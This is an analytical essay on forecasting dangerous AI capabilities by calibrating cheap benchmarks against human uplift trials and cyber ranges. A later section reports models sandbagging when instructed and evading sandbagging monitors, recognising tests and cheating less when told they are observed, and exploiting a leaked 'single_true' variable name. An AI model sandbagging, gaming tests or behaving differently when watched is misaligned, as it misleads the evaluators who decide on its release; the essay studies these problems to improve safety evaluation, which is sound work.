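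An AI model could produce the same paradox if its remaining mistakes became harder to spot. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and its errors are so crude that users notice and fix three quarters of them. Users then act on a wrong answer 5% of the time and have a 60% chance of getting through ten steps in a row. A newer model answers 90% correctly, but its errors are plausible and users catch only one in ten. They act on a wrong answer 9% of the time, and their chance of getting through the ten steps is 39%. Users succeed about a third less often with the newer model, even though its benchmark score is ten points higher. These numbers are invented, but experts who tested Opus 4.6 for Anthropic did observe that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

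Uplift compares people who use a model with a control group who don't, and the model's benchmark score can't predict how the control group will do. In Anthropic's protocol trials, the control group scored higher when participants had extra days. A benchmark could therefore predict perfectly how well people do with a model and still mispredict uplift.

### What one trial contributes

In the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, the line through the trials has slope ρ, and a trial's distance from the line is the discrepancy plus noise. A single trial gives only one point, and a line of any slope can pass through it. From the Active Site trial alone, a developer can therefore estimate the approximate level of uplift for mid-2025 models, but not the slope, which they would need to predict the effect of a better model.

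The trial also has no single benchmark score, because participants used a mixture of models and two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available before it ended. Its uplift estimate of 1.42 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. If a second trial of newer models were equally precise, its estimate would have to be about 2.4 times as high, or around 3.5, for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing two trials of this size would therefore probably not detect a model that doubled novices' uplift.

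More trials help in two ways, by reducing the effect of noise and by revealing how far results typically fall from the line. With two trials, the line passes through both points exactly and gives no indication of its own error. From three trials on, one can calculate a 95% range for a new model. For a model in the middle of the scores already tested, the standard formula gives

| Number of trials | Range on either side of the prediction, in multiples of the estimated typical error |
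|---|---|
| 3 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.2 |

Three trials are close to useless for this purpose, five are tolerable, and going beyond ten adds little. METR would like a trial every six months, and at that rate five would take more than two years. A Gaussian process with informative priors could produce a narrower range from fewer trials, but the extra precision would come from the priors.

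A cheaper way to get several data points is to randomly assign participants in one trial to different AI models. All participants then have the same tasks, laboratory and time limit, and the models can be compared with each other without a control group. METR's pilot with two Anthropic models had this design. Medical researchers with only a few trials sometimes split them by hospital to get more data points, but this would not work for a benchmark because a model's score is the same in every laboratory.

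Such a design makes each group smaller. If Active Site had divided its 77 AI users among three models, each group would have had about 26 people and one or two completions of the core sequence. Even in cell culture, a difference between 60% success with one model and 80% with another would have had a standard error of 12 percentage points. To learn much about the slope, the organisers would have to include a clearly weaker model as well as the best ones, and score how far each participant got.

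## Extrapolation to models unlike those already tested

Participants in the Active Site trial used models from mid-2025, and developers now want to know about much stronger models. Running more trials doesn't remove this difficulty, because the next model usually scores above every model with a paired result. A forecast for that model therefore requires extrapolation, which means extending the fitted relation past its last data point. Gaussian processes are good at predicting between data points, but O'Hagan has used a very simple example to show how they can fail at extrapolation.

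### The simple machine

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, imagines a machine that turns effort x into work. In theory each unit of effort yields the same amount of work, so the simulator is a straight line:

η(x) = βx

The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with the effort:

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The parameter β is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, where friction hardly matters, and its true value is 0.65. An engineer who doesn't know this value takes noisy measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4.

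Suppose first that the engineer ignores the discrepancy and fits the straight line:

| Measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

More data makes the engineer more confident of a wrong slope. The estimated slope also depends on the range of efforts measured. With unlimited data, it is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. A slope of 0.565 predicts 3.39 units of work at an effort of 6, where the machine produces 3.0, and 11.3 units at an effort of 20, where it produces 6.5.

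O'Hagan's second example is closer to forecasting an unseen danger. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools, and the engineer wants to know its highest temperature. The true peak is 12.17, at time 2.24. With 91 measurements from times between 0.2 and 2, all before the peak, the fitted simulator predicts 14.75 with a standard deviation of only 0.38. With measurements only up to time 1, it predicts 19.42. Its estimate is close to the true peak only when the measurements continue well past it, in which case it predicts 11.85.

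O'Hagan then adds a discrepancy to the simple machine, as in the 2001 paper with Kennedy:

z = βx + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement, and the prior mean of δ is zero. The range of plausible values for β becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value, but it still excludes the true one. Predictions at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, are accurate and improve with more measurements. Predictions at x = 6 don't improve, because all the measurements were taken at x below 4. O'Hagan considers the prediction at x = 6 still acceptable but warns that predictions get worse further from the data.

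### Why more data doesn't settle the forecast

The data can't separate β from the discrepancy. For any β the engineer picks, the discrepancy δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx makes the equation match reality perfectly. At x = 4, the discrepancy is −0.43 if β is 0.65 and +0.17 if β is 0.5. Both versions fit every possible measurement between 0 and 4 equally well, so β is not identifiable.

This does no harm within the range of the data, because a prediction needs only the sum of βx and δ(x), which the data determine. Far outside that range, δ returns to its prior mean of zero and only βx remains. At x = 20, the first version then predicts 13 and the second predicts 10. The choice between the versions depends on the prior, and both predictions are far above the true value of 6.5.

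Researchers have proposed several remedies for the 2001 method. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) favours one that prevents the discrepancy from having the same effect as a change in the parameter. For the simple machine, this means that x times δ(x) must average zero over the tested range. This leaves only one possible value of β, which is 0.565 for efforts between 0.1 and 4, the same value that the straight-line fit approaches. The remedy makes β identifiable by defining it as the slope that best fits the data in the tested range, so it does not help with predictions at x = 6, outside that range.

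In the equation for AI tests, the scale factor ρ takes the place of β. Suppose that, across the models tested so far, each extra logit on a benchmark goes with 1.5 extra logits in human trials. These results fit both a scale factor of 1.5 with no discrepancy and a scale factor of 1 with a discrepancy that rises by half a logit for each extra benchmark logit. For a much stronger model, under the first, predicted success keeps rising at the same rate, whereas under the second, the discrepancy fades and the forecast drops back towards the benchmark's own rate. Only a full-scale test of a stronger model, or knowledge from elsewhere, could show which is right.

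### A correction that fades with distance

An invented example shows what this does to a safety forecast. A developer has a paired result for one model. The proxy alone implied a 50% success rate in a human trial, but the trial found 12%, which is 2.0 logits lower. The trial's noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 logits. The developer gives the discrepancy a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 logit and a length scale of 1, measured on some scale of general ability. For a new model at distance d from the tested one, the predicted correction is

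−2.0 × exp(−d²/2) / (1 + 0.7²)

To isolate the effect of the correction, let the proxy alone imply 50% for every new model too. The last column gives the forecast if the trial had instead found a success rate 2.0 logits higher than the proxy implied, or 88%:

| Distance | Correction (logits) | Standard deviation | Corrected forecast | Forecast if the trial had shown +2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.34 | 0.57 | 21% | 79% |
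| 0.5 | −1.18 | 0.69 | 23% | 77% |
| 1 | −0.81 | 0.87 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0.99 | 45% | 55% |

Even at distance 0, the method attributes about a third of the surprise to noise. As the distance grows, the correction fades and both forecasts return to the 50% that the proxy alone implies. Green, Chodora and Atamturktur make the same point about engineering models in *On the Identification of Model Error through Observations of Time-varying Parameters*. Where there are no data, a Gaussian process returns very quickly to its user's prior assumptions.

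This drift makes the forecast cautious if the proxy overstates danger. Suppose the true discrepancy stays at −2.0, so the new model's true success rate is also 12%. At distance 2 the developer expects 45% and may restrict a fairly harmless model. The drift is unsafe if the proxy understates danger by the same amount. The true rate is then 88%, but the forecast falls from 79% to 55% simply because the new model is further from the tested one.

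The error range gives only partial protection. In the unsafe case, the 95% range at distance 2 runs from 15% to 89%, which just includes the true success rate. The range never extends more than about 2 logits on either side of the estimate, because the developer chose a prior standard deviation of 1. If the proxy understated the new model's success by 3 logits, the true rate would be 95%, outside the range.

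Proxy evaluations have erred in both directions. Mid-2025 models helped novices much less in the Active Site trial than biology benchmarks had suggested. Short hacking tasks gave little warning of the jump from no successes to only successes on Zero Energy. On this evidence, a prior mean of zero is a more dangerous default for hacking than for laboratory work.

The developer could instead assume that the discrepancy varies around an unknown constant, and give that constant a prior standard deviation of 2 logits. At distance 2, the correction in the first case is then −1.51 instead of −0.18, and the forecast is 18%. The 95% range runs from 1.5% to 77%, which is reasonably wide given how little one trial can establish about a distant model. But keeping the correction isn't always safer than letting it fade, because a correction of −1.51 makes the forecast too low if novices have become better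 at using AI models since the trial.

### Constraints on the discrepancy

Knowing how the discrepancy behaves can help recover a parameter's true value when more data can't. In the simple machine, the engineer knows that friction doesn't reduce the machine's output at zero effort and reduces it more as effort increases. O'Hagan therefore required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. This rules out a β of 0.5, because its discrepancy would have a slope of +0.15 at x = 0. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) reports that the true β was recovered only with realistic assumptions of this kind.

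To extrapolate, the engineer also has to know how the discrepancy behaves beyond the data. O'Hagan calls this "seriously challenging". Green and colleagues read the 2014 paper as advising against extrapolation even when the assumptions are realistic.

A few constraints are well justified for AI tests. If a proxy measures one step that an attack requires, and the model gets the same tools and number of tries in both tests, success on the whole attack can't exceed success on that step. The discrepancy, meaning the attack success rate minus the proxy success rate, therefore can't be positive. A developer could also require that predicted success never falls as general ability rises, so that the forecast for a stronger model can't drop below the fitted values for models already tested. This rule could be wrong, for example if a newer model's mistakes were harder for users to spot, but it would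 usually err on the side of caution by predicting too much success.

Other constraints sound reasonable but aren't justified. In the computer-based study of novices, people with AI did better on Humanity's Last Exam than the best model alone. A constraint that novices with AI never do better than the AI alone, because they add mistakes of their own, would have been wrong there. The engineer knows from physics which way friction works, but nobody has a comparable theory of what novices do with a chatbot, so a sign constraint on their effect would mostly reflect the developer's hopes.

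### Holding out the newest models

A developer can also check how well a method extrapolates by fitting it to older models, using it to predict the newest models' results, and comparing the predictions with the known results. Holding out models at random is a much easier test, because the fitted data then usually include models both older and newer than the one held out.

Green and colleagues' spring example shows why the choice matters. The real spring stiffens as it stretches, but they used a simulator that leaves this out. Fitted to 50 seconds of gentle shaking, the simulator closely predicted the rest of a 200-second recording. Its estimated stiffness was slightly too high, which made up for the missing effect, and the fit counted the remaining error as measurement noise. The predictions failed when Green and colleagues doubled the strength of the shaking, and more held-out data from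 gentle shaking would not have revealed the problem.

AI benchmarks show the same contrast. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small number of its questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. In the easy test, they learned from a random 75% of the models and predicted the rest. In the hard test, they learned from the weakest 50% and predicted the strongest 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points:

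| Method | Random models, 50 questions | Strongest models, 50 questions | Strongest models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets of questions | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression method was the best of 11 in the easy test, but in the hard test its error was nearly three times that of a plain average. Asking four times as many questions barely reduced this error, because it came from applying a relation learned on weak models to strong ones. The plain average avoided this problem because it uses no data from other models.

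Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) works like prediction-powered inference, with predictions from the older models' answers as the proxy scores. Its correction comes from the new model itself, so it still works when that model is unlike the older ones. The benefit was small, though, and almost disappeared with 200 questions.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found much the same with newer methods. Their own method, which selects informative questions that don't duplicate one another, did best when old and new models were similar. When they fitted it to weaker models and tested it on the top 30% of models, random sampling beat every method except AIPW.

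A small human trial of the new model can reduce uncertainty about that model more than a large trial of an old one. In the invented example, the old trial reduces the standard deviation at distance 2 only from 1.00 to 0.99. A trial of the new model with twice the noise, which needs about a quarter as many people, would reduce it to 0.81.

Predictions of a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others have been more accurate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation among models on benchmarks they shared. It then predicted the scores of 27 models, using only the scores of models released earlier and a few of each new model's own. The typical error was 9.20 points with one of the new model's own scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57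 with ten.

The last figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count the scores they gave the method as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 known scores, ten of which were given, the median error is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors. This hardly affects the first figure, which is also more relevant to a developer with little information about a new model. In a separate test, the method predicted scores for the newest third of models better when it learned from the middle third than when it learned from the oldest third. Old paired results therefore become less useful as models advance, even for ordinary benchmarks.

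Researchers have been testing predictions on stronger or later models for a few years. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fitted its curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. It also registered predictions for models that did not yet exist. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. It fitted to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Its best method predicted a general ability score from the release date, then predicted the benchmark result from that score. For the best models of each period, this method's typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the result directly from the date.

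These backtests used six ordinary benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues then forecast results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but did not backtest the method there. A backtest also can't detect a change that begins after its last model, and they warn that their forecasts could be too low because most of the data predate models that reason at length before answering.

*PACE*, which predicted agent benchmark scores from questions that are cheap to run, tested its predictions by holding out one model at a time, regardless of release date. Holding out the newest models would better show how well it predicts the next release. Laboratory trials provide too little data for either test. With five paired results, a developer could fit the first three and predict the fourth, then fit the first four and predict the fifth. That gives only two prediction errors, so a method could easily pass by luck.

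Cyber ranges are the best place to start, since AISI has tested enough models on The Last Ones for a short backtest. Green and colleagues' technique might also help there. They let a supposedly constant parameter change over time and treat any change as a sign that the simulator is missing something. The equivalent would be to estimate ρ separately for each generation of models. If ρ kept rising, a forecast that held it constant would be too low for the next generation.

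### Models that differ in kind

A new model can also be unlike the tested ones without being stronger, because its developer trained it differently. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and said that it planned to publish the model's weights, for anyone to download, by 4 November. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

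| Model | Tasks solved | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the material | 90.5% | 2.25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 1.45 |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This is a loss of 0.80 on the logit scale, a little over a quarter of what the model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. The cuts therefore reduced hacking ability substantially, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

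A general ability score would probably not reflect most of the change, because the cuts targeted attack material and should have had much less effect on mathematics or ordinary programming. Moonshot says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models at hacking, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Yet a forecast based only on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, would rank Kimi higher at hacking, since it scored 65.7% on that test and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%.

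A test of hacking itself registers the change, but its effect on the full-scale result is unclear. If an attack had ten steps, each as hard as Moonshot's tasks, the cuts would reduce success on the whole attack from 37% to 12%. If the model could find the missing knowledge on the web during an attack, the cuts might hardly reduce success. The proxy would then understate the danger of filtered models in particular, and a correction learned on unfiltered models would not account for this. Once the weights of a filtered model are public, someone could also train the missing material back in.

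Kimi K3 already differed from American models before Moonshot made these cuts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested it together. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models reached 28.5. The gap was wider on one part of ExploitBench. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing in 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

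The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that one possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap between open and closed models more to reliability over long operations than to basic security knowledge. If so, a proxy made of knowledge questions would overstate Kimi K3's ability to carry out a full attack, compared with a US model with the same score.

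Evaluators can allow for such differences by splitting the discrepancy into a part that all developers share and a part specific to each developer. In the invented example, suppose that each part accounts for half of the variance. A trial of one developer's model is then weak evidence about another's. At distance 1, the correction shrinks from −0.81 when the same developer made both models to −0.41 when another developer made the new one, and the standard deviation rises from 0.87 to 0.97.

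However, sharing a developer may be a poor guide to whether two models are similar. Prediction errors did not clearly increase when Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all the other models from the new model's developer, but they did increase when the hidden models were those whose scores most closely followed the new model's. This suggests measuring the distance between models by their benchmark scores, but those scores have to cover the ability in question. The two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have almost the same scores in mathematics, science and ordinary coding, although one fails twice as many hacking tasks as the other.

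## Scores changed by the test itself: weak elicitation, sandbagging and leaked answers

Moonshot's cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores by making the model worse at hacking. A score can also change while the model's ability stays the same, if evaluators give the model a larger token budget, the model recognises the test, or the answers were in its training data. Engineers rarely have this problem, since a wing simulator calculates the same drag no matter who runs it or why.

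The effect on the Kennedy–O'Hagan equation is easiest to see on the logit scale. Let s_L and s_H be the amounts by which the conditions of testing shift the cheap and full-scale results away from what the model's ability alone would produce. If δ is the discrepancy without these shifts, evaluators will measure

measured discrepancy = δ + s_H − ρ s_L

In a hypothetical example, the scale factor is 1 and a model would score 80% on the proxy test and 50% on the full-scale test if neither score were distorted. Each distortion in the table shifts the affected score by one logit. The forecast uses a correction estimated from earlier models whose scores were not distorted.

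| Situation | Cheap score | Forecast | Full-scale result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Weak elicitation in both tests | 60% | 27% | 27% |
| Deliberate underperformance on the cheap test only | 60% | 27% | 50% |
| Leaked answers to the cheap test | 92% | 73% | 50% |

Weak elicitation and sandbagging lead to the same proxy score and the same forecast, which is far too low. A full-scale test exposes the error if the model sandbagged only on the proxy test. If evaluators elicited the model weakly in both tests, the full-scale result matches the forecast, but an attacker who elicits the model better still succeeds half the time.

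Repeating the weakly elicited test reduces random error but doesn't reduce a bias that both tests share. After 40 attempts, the estimate is about 27% with a standard error of 7 percentage points. After 1,000 attempts, the standard error is 1.4 points, but the estimate is still about 27%. Extra measurements similarly made O'Hagan's engineer more confident in a wrong slope.

### How far scores rise with effort

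AISI measured how much scores depend on computing effort. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, it gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and let them submit as many answers as they liked, up to a very high limit:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
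| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks may be small because their usual token budgets were already large. Scores on HealthBench hardly improved even with about 600 times as many tokens, so a small budget doesn't always mean a misleading score. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, so adding 12 points to every model's score would not correct the scores.

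The larger budget helped more when models got feedback. In AISI's tests on Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they weren't. Attackers often find out at once whether an exploit worked, while someone growing cells may wait days for a result. Tests without feedback are therefore more likely to understate models' ability at hacking than at laboratory work. AISI did give feedback in its own hacking tests, and on a set of 71 short challenges all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

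Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving. If evaluators keep the budget fixed, s_L and s_H can become more negative with each generation. The relation between the two tests may then look steady even as both scores fall further below what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

Refusals also lower scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how for making biological weapons. The model scored 63%, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raises the score to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. SecureBio prefers to leave refused questions out, which would give 86% here, also above the baseline.

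GPT-6 Astra also refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so comparing raw scores across generations partly measures changes in safety training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared open models with and without their safeguards. The difference in estimated dangerous capability grew with model size in both families it studied, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A fixed correction for refusals, based on the small models, would therefore have been too small for the large ones. The paper estimated dangerous capability indirectly, by multiplying how often a model answered dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless ones.

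### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. To sandbag selectively, a model has to recognise the test and act on that recognition. Researchers have much better evidence about the first step than the second.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest. Asking directly probably shows the most that a model can recognise, provided it answers honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a method that does not depend on honest answers, examining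 models' internal activity instead. In all six models it studied, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from deployment prompts.

Models also mention tests without being asked. When Apollo Research ran GPT-6 Astra through scenarios that tempt a model to deceive or sabotage, it expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At GPT-6 Astra's highest effort, the rate was 51%. But when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in only 9.6% of cases. Apollo and OpenAI used different methods, but their results suggest that realistic tests are harder to recognise.

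It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. OpenAI's replay supports this. GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in the cases where neither model had expressed awareness of being tested. If GPT-6 Astra had behaved well only because it noticed the test, its advantage should have shrunk in those cases.

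Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how, or how much, the choices changed. A developer would need that information to estimate s_L.

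A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable models shows how a new model could break an old correction. As peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes it, the models worked on a task that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut. In some runs the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

| Model | Shortcuts without the sentence | Shortcuts with it | Change in logits |
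|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −0.2 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −1.9 |

The label hardly mattered for Fable 5.1 but mattered a great deal for its successor, so someone who had studied only Fable 5.1 would have missed the effect. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It also measured cheating, which reflects a model's inclination rather than its capability. But a dangerous-capability score could change in the same way, and paired results from earlier models would not reveal it.

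Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, not how well they score on tests of ability, but OpenAI has one finding on deliberate underperformance. When it instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught, even by monitors built to detect sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that such findings come largely from tests that push the model to evade monitoring. The finding is not evidence that the model underperforms without being told to, but it does mean that a clean monitoring report can't establish that s_L is zero.

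Laboratory trials with novices are probably the hardest tests for a model to recognise, since the questions come from real people with real problems at the bench. Benchmarks of exam questions are much easier to recognise. If a model underperformed only when it recognised a test, its benchmark score would fall but its trial result wouldn't, as in the third row of the first table. In hacking, both the proxy and the full-scale test may be recognisable. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation, but AISI does not yet know how much this influenced what the model did. Recognising a test could also raise a model's score, because a model that believes nothing real is at stake may attack more freely than it would outside the test.

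### Leaked answers and training for the test

Leaks usually happen by accident. Test questions get published, and the next model is trained on web data that contains them. OpenAI suspects that something similar is behind GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which consists of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given. It then recalled a different, publicly documented flaw and used it to run code of its own choosing. Recalling a known flaw is useful to an attacker whose target hasn't installed the fix, but it is little evidence that the model can break into up-to-date software.

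The test materials can also give the answer away. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five proteins bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that exactly one did, because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

Developers can have incentives to deliberately raise or lower scores. A company that wants to advertise its coding model gains from a high benchmark score, and may choose training data that resembles the benchmark. A high score on a dangerous-capability test, however, can delay a release. SecureBio warns that a firm could therefore suppress its model's performance on such a test while the underlying ability keeps growing, though it doesn't accuse any firm of doing so. Suppression has the same effect in the equation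 as sandbagging, but people make the decision rather than the model. Refusal training can have a similar effect without any intent to mislead, which is a good reason to publish adjusted scores next to the raw ones, as OpenAI does.

Training models for the proxy test makes the scale factor outdated. Suppose that from one generation to the next, greater ability raises both scores by one logit, and training for the proxy test raises the proxy score by another. The full-scale score then rises half as much as the proxy score. A developer who still uses a scale factor of 1 will overestimate the danger, which is safer than underestimating it.

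The more serious mistake comes after the developer updates the scale factor to 0.5. Suppose the next model's score on the cheap evaluation rises by two logits through ability alone, perhaps because the developer has stopped training for the test. If the full-scale success rate was 12% before, the developer now forecasts 27%, but the true rate is 50%. The forecast is too low because the updated scale factor reflected how the previous model was trained, and the training has since changed.

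### Private items, further training and repeated pairs

The most direct remedy for leaks is to keep test items private. SecureBio recommends leaving some questions unpublished and adding canary strings, unusual sequences of characters in the test files that make it possible to find copies in training data. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public only after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so leaks didn't create the gap between the two models, though they may have inflated the original score. GPT-6 Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

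Another of OpenAI's tests, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets, 21 of which involve previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. These results gave a much clearer warning of the difference between the two models than Irregular's short tasks had, though this may be more because the targets were hard than because the flaws were unknown.

Old human trials can still be used after a developer switches to private questions. The developer can run the new questions on the models from those trials, if the models are still available, and pair the new scores with the old trial results. But outsiders can't examine a secret test, so SecureBio suggests sharing it privately with auditors. Private questions also don't fix weak elicitation, and a model may recognise a secret test as easily as a published one.

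Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Evaluators train a copy of the model on examples of the task, or remove its tendency to refuse, and test it again. This corrects for refusals and much weak elicitation, and it may also overcome sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart expect it to work where people can supply good examples, such as known software flaws. They expect it to fail where the model's ability exceeds its trainers' or where nobody has thought of the attack. Removing refusals doesn't always raise scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, while a version OpenAI had trained not to refuse scored 0.35.

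Evaluators should try about as hard to elicit dangerous capabilities as the attackers they worry about would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety plans, quotes one plan that requires this. The review gives this part of the plan 75% and asks for more detail about the resources it assumes attackers have. If evaluators improve elicitation only on the proxy test, the measured discrepancy between it and the full-scale test falls even though the model is the same, so they have to improve elicitation on both tests or keep track of the difference in elicitation.

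One way to keep track is to make effort an input. Writing e for the logarithm of the token budget, the equation becomes

y_H(x, e) = ρ f_L(x, e) + δ(x, e) + ε

Evaluators would run the cheap test at several budgets, run the full-scale test at one or two, and forecast the result at the budget of a plausible attacker. This fits AISI's advice to report ability as a function of computing effort instead of as a single score. AISI also gives a simple check on whether a test has stopped too early:

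slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and AISI treats anything below 1 as weak growth. If a model scores 57% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million, the slope is 10, so the token limit is clearly too low. The method detects errors due to small budgets, but not those due to a missing tool, a leaked answer or deliberate underperformance. It is also hard to apply to a human trial, where effort includes the participants' time and skill.

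Repeating both tests on new models can catch errors that affect the two differently, including leaks, training for the cheap test and sandbagging only on it. It doesn't identify the cause, since a trial result below the forecast could mean that answers leaked or that participants used the model badly. A small trial could also miss the error. The previous section's invented trial had a standard error of 0.7 logits, so a shift of one logit would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero. Even if the forecast were exact, the trial would need about twice as many participants to bring that shift to two standard errors.

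None of this reveals a bias that both tests share, unless evaluators also change how they elicit the model. Retesting old models with new tools gives some idea of the size of that bias. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on one set of software flaws was a gain of 3.8 logits, and it exploited all of them when allowed several attempts. That example is old and may be extreme, but a collection of such retests would give a developer a realistic prior for what current tests miss. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 logit and each trial has noise of 0.7 logits. The standard deviation for what the model could do in the full-scale test is then 1.22 logits after one trial and 1.02 after ten trials of the same model, and further trials would never bring it below 1.

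## Deciding when a cheap test is enough

Even with carefully calibrated cheap tests, a developer has to decide whether to release a model while uncertain about the full-scale result. Company safety plans usually tie that decision to a threshold, such as a certain level of uplift. The most useful output of a calibration is therefore the probability that the full-scale result would exceed the threshold. This probability can be too high to ignore even when the best prediction is well below the threshold.

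### Threshold probabilities and unequal costs

The Active Site trial provides a real starting point, with its estimated uplift of 1.42 on a typical task and 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose that the true uplift is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a centre of 1.4. The standard deviation on the log scale is then

(log 2.62 − log 0.74) / 3.92 = 0.32

This distribution gives an 85% probability that AI helps at all, close to the 85.5% in the trial's own analysis, so the lognormal shape seems reasonable. A threshold uplift of 2 lies 1.1 standard deviations above the centre, and the probability of exceeding it is about 13%.

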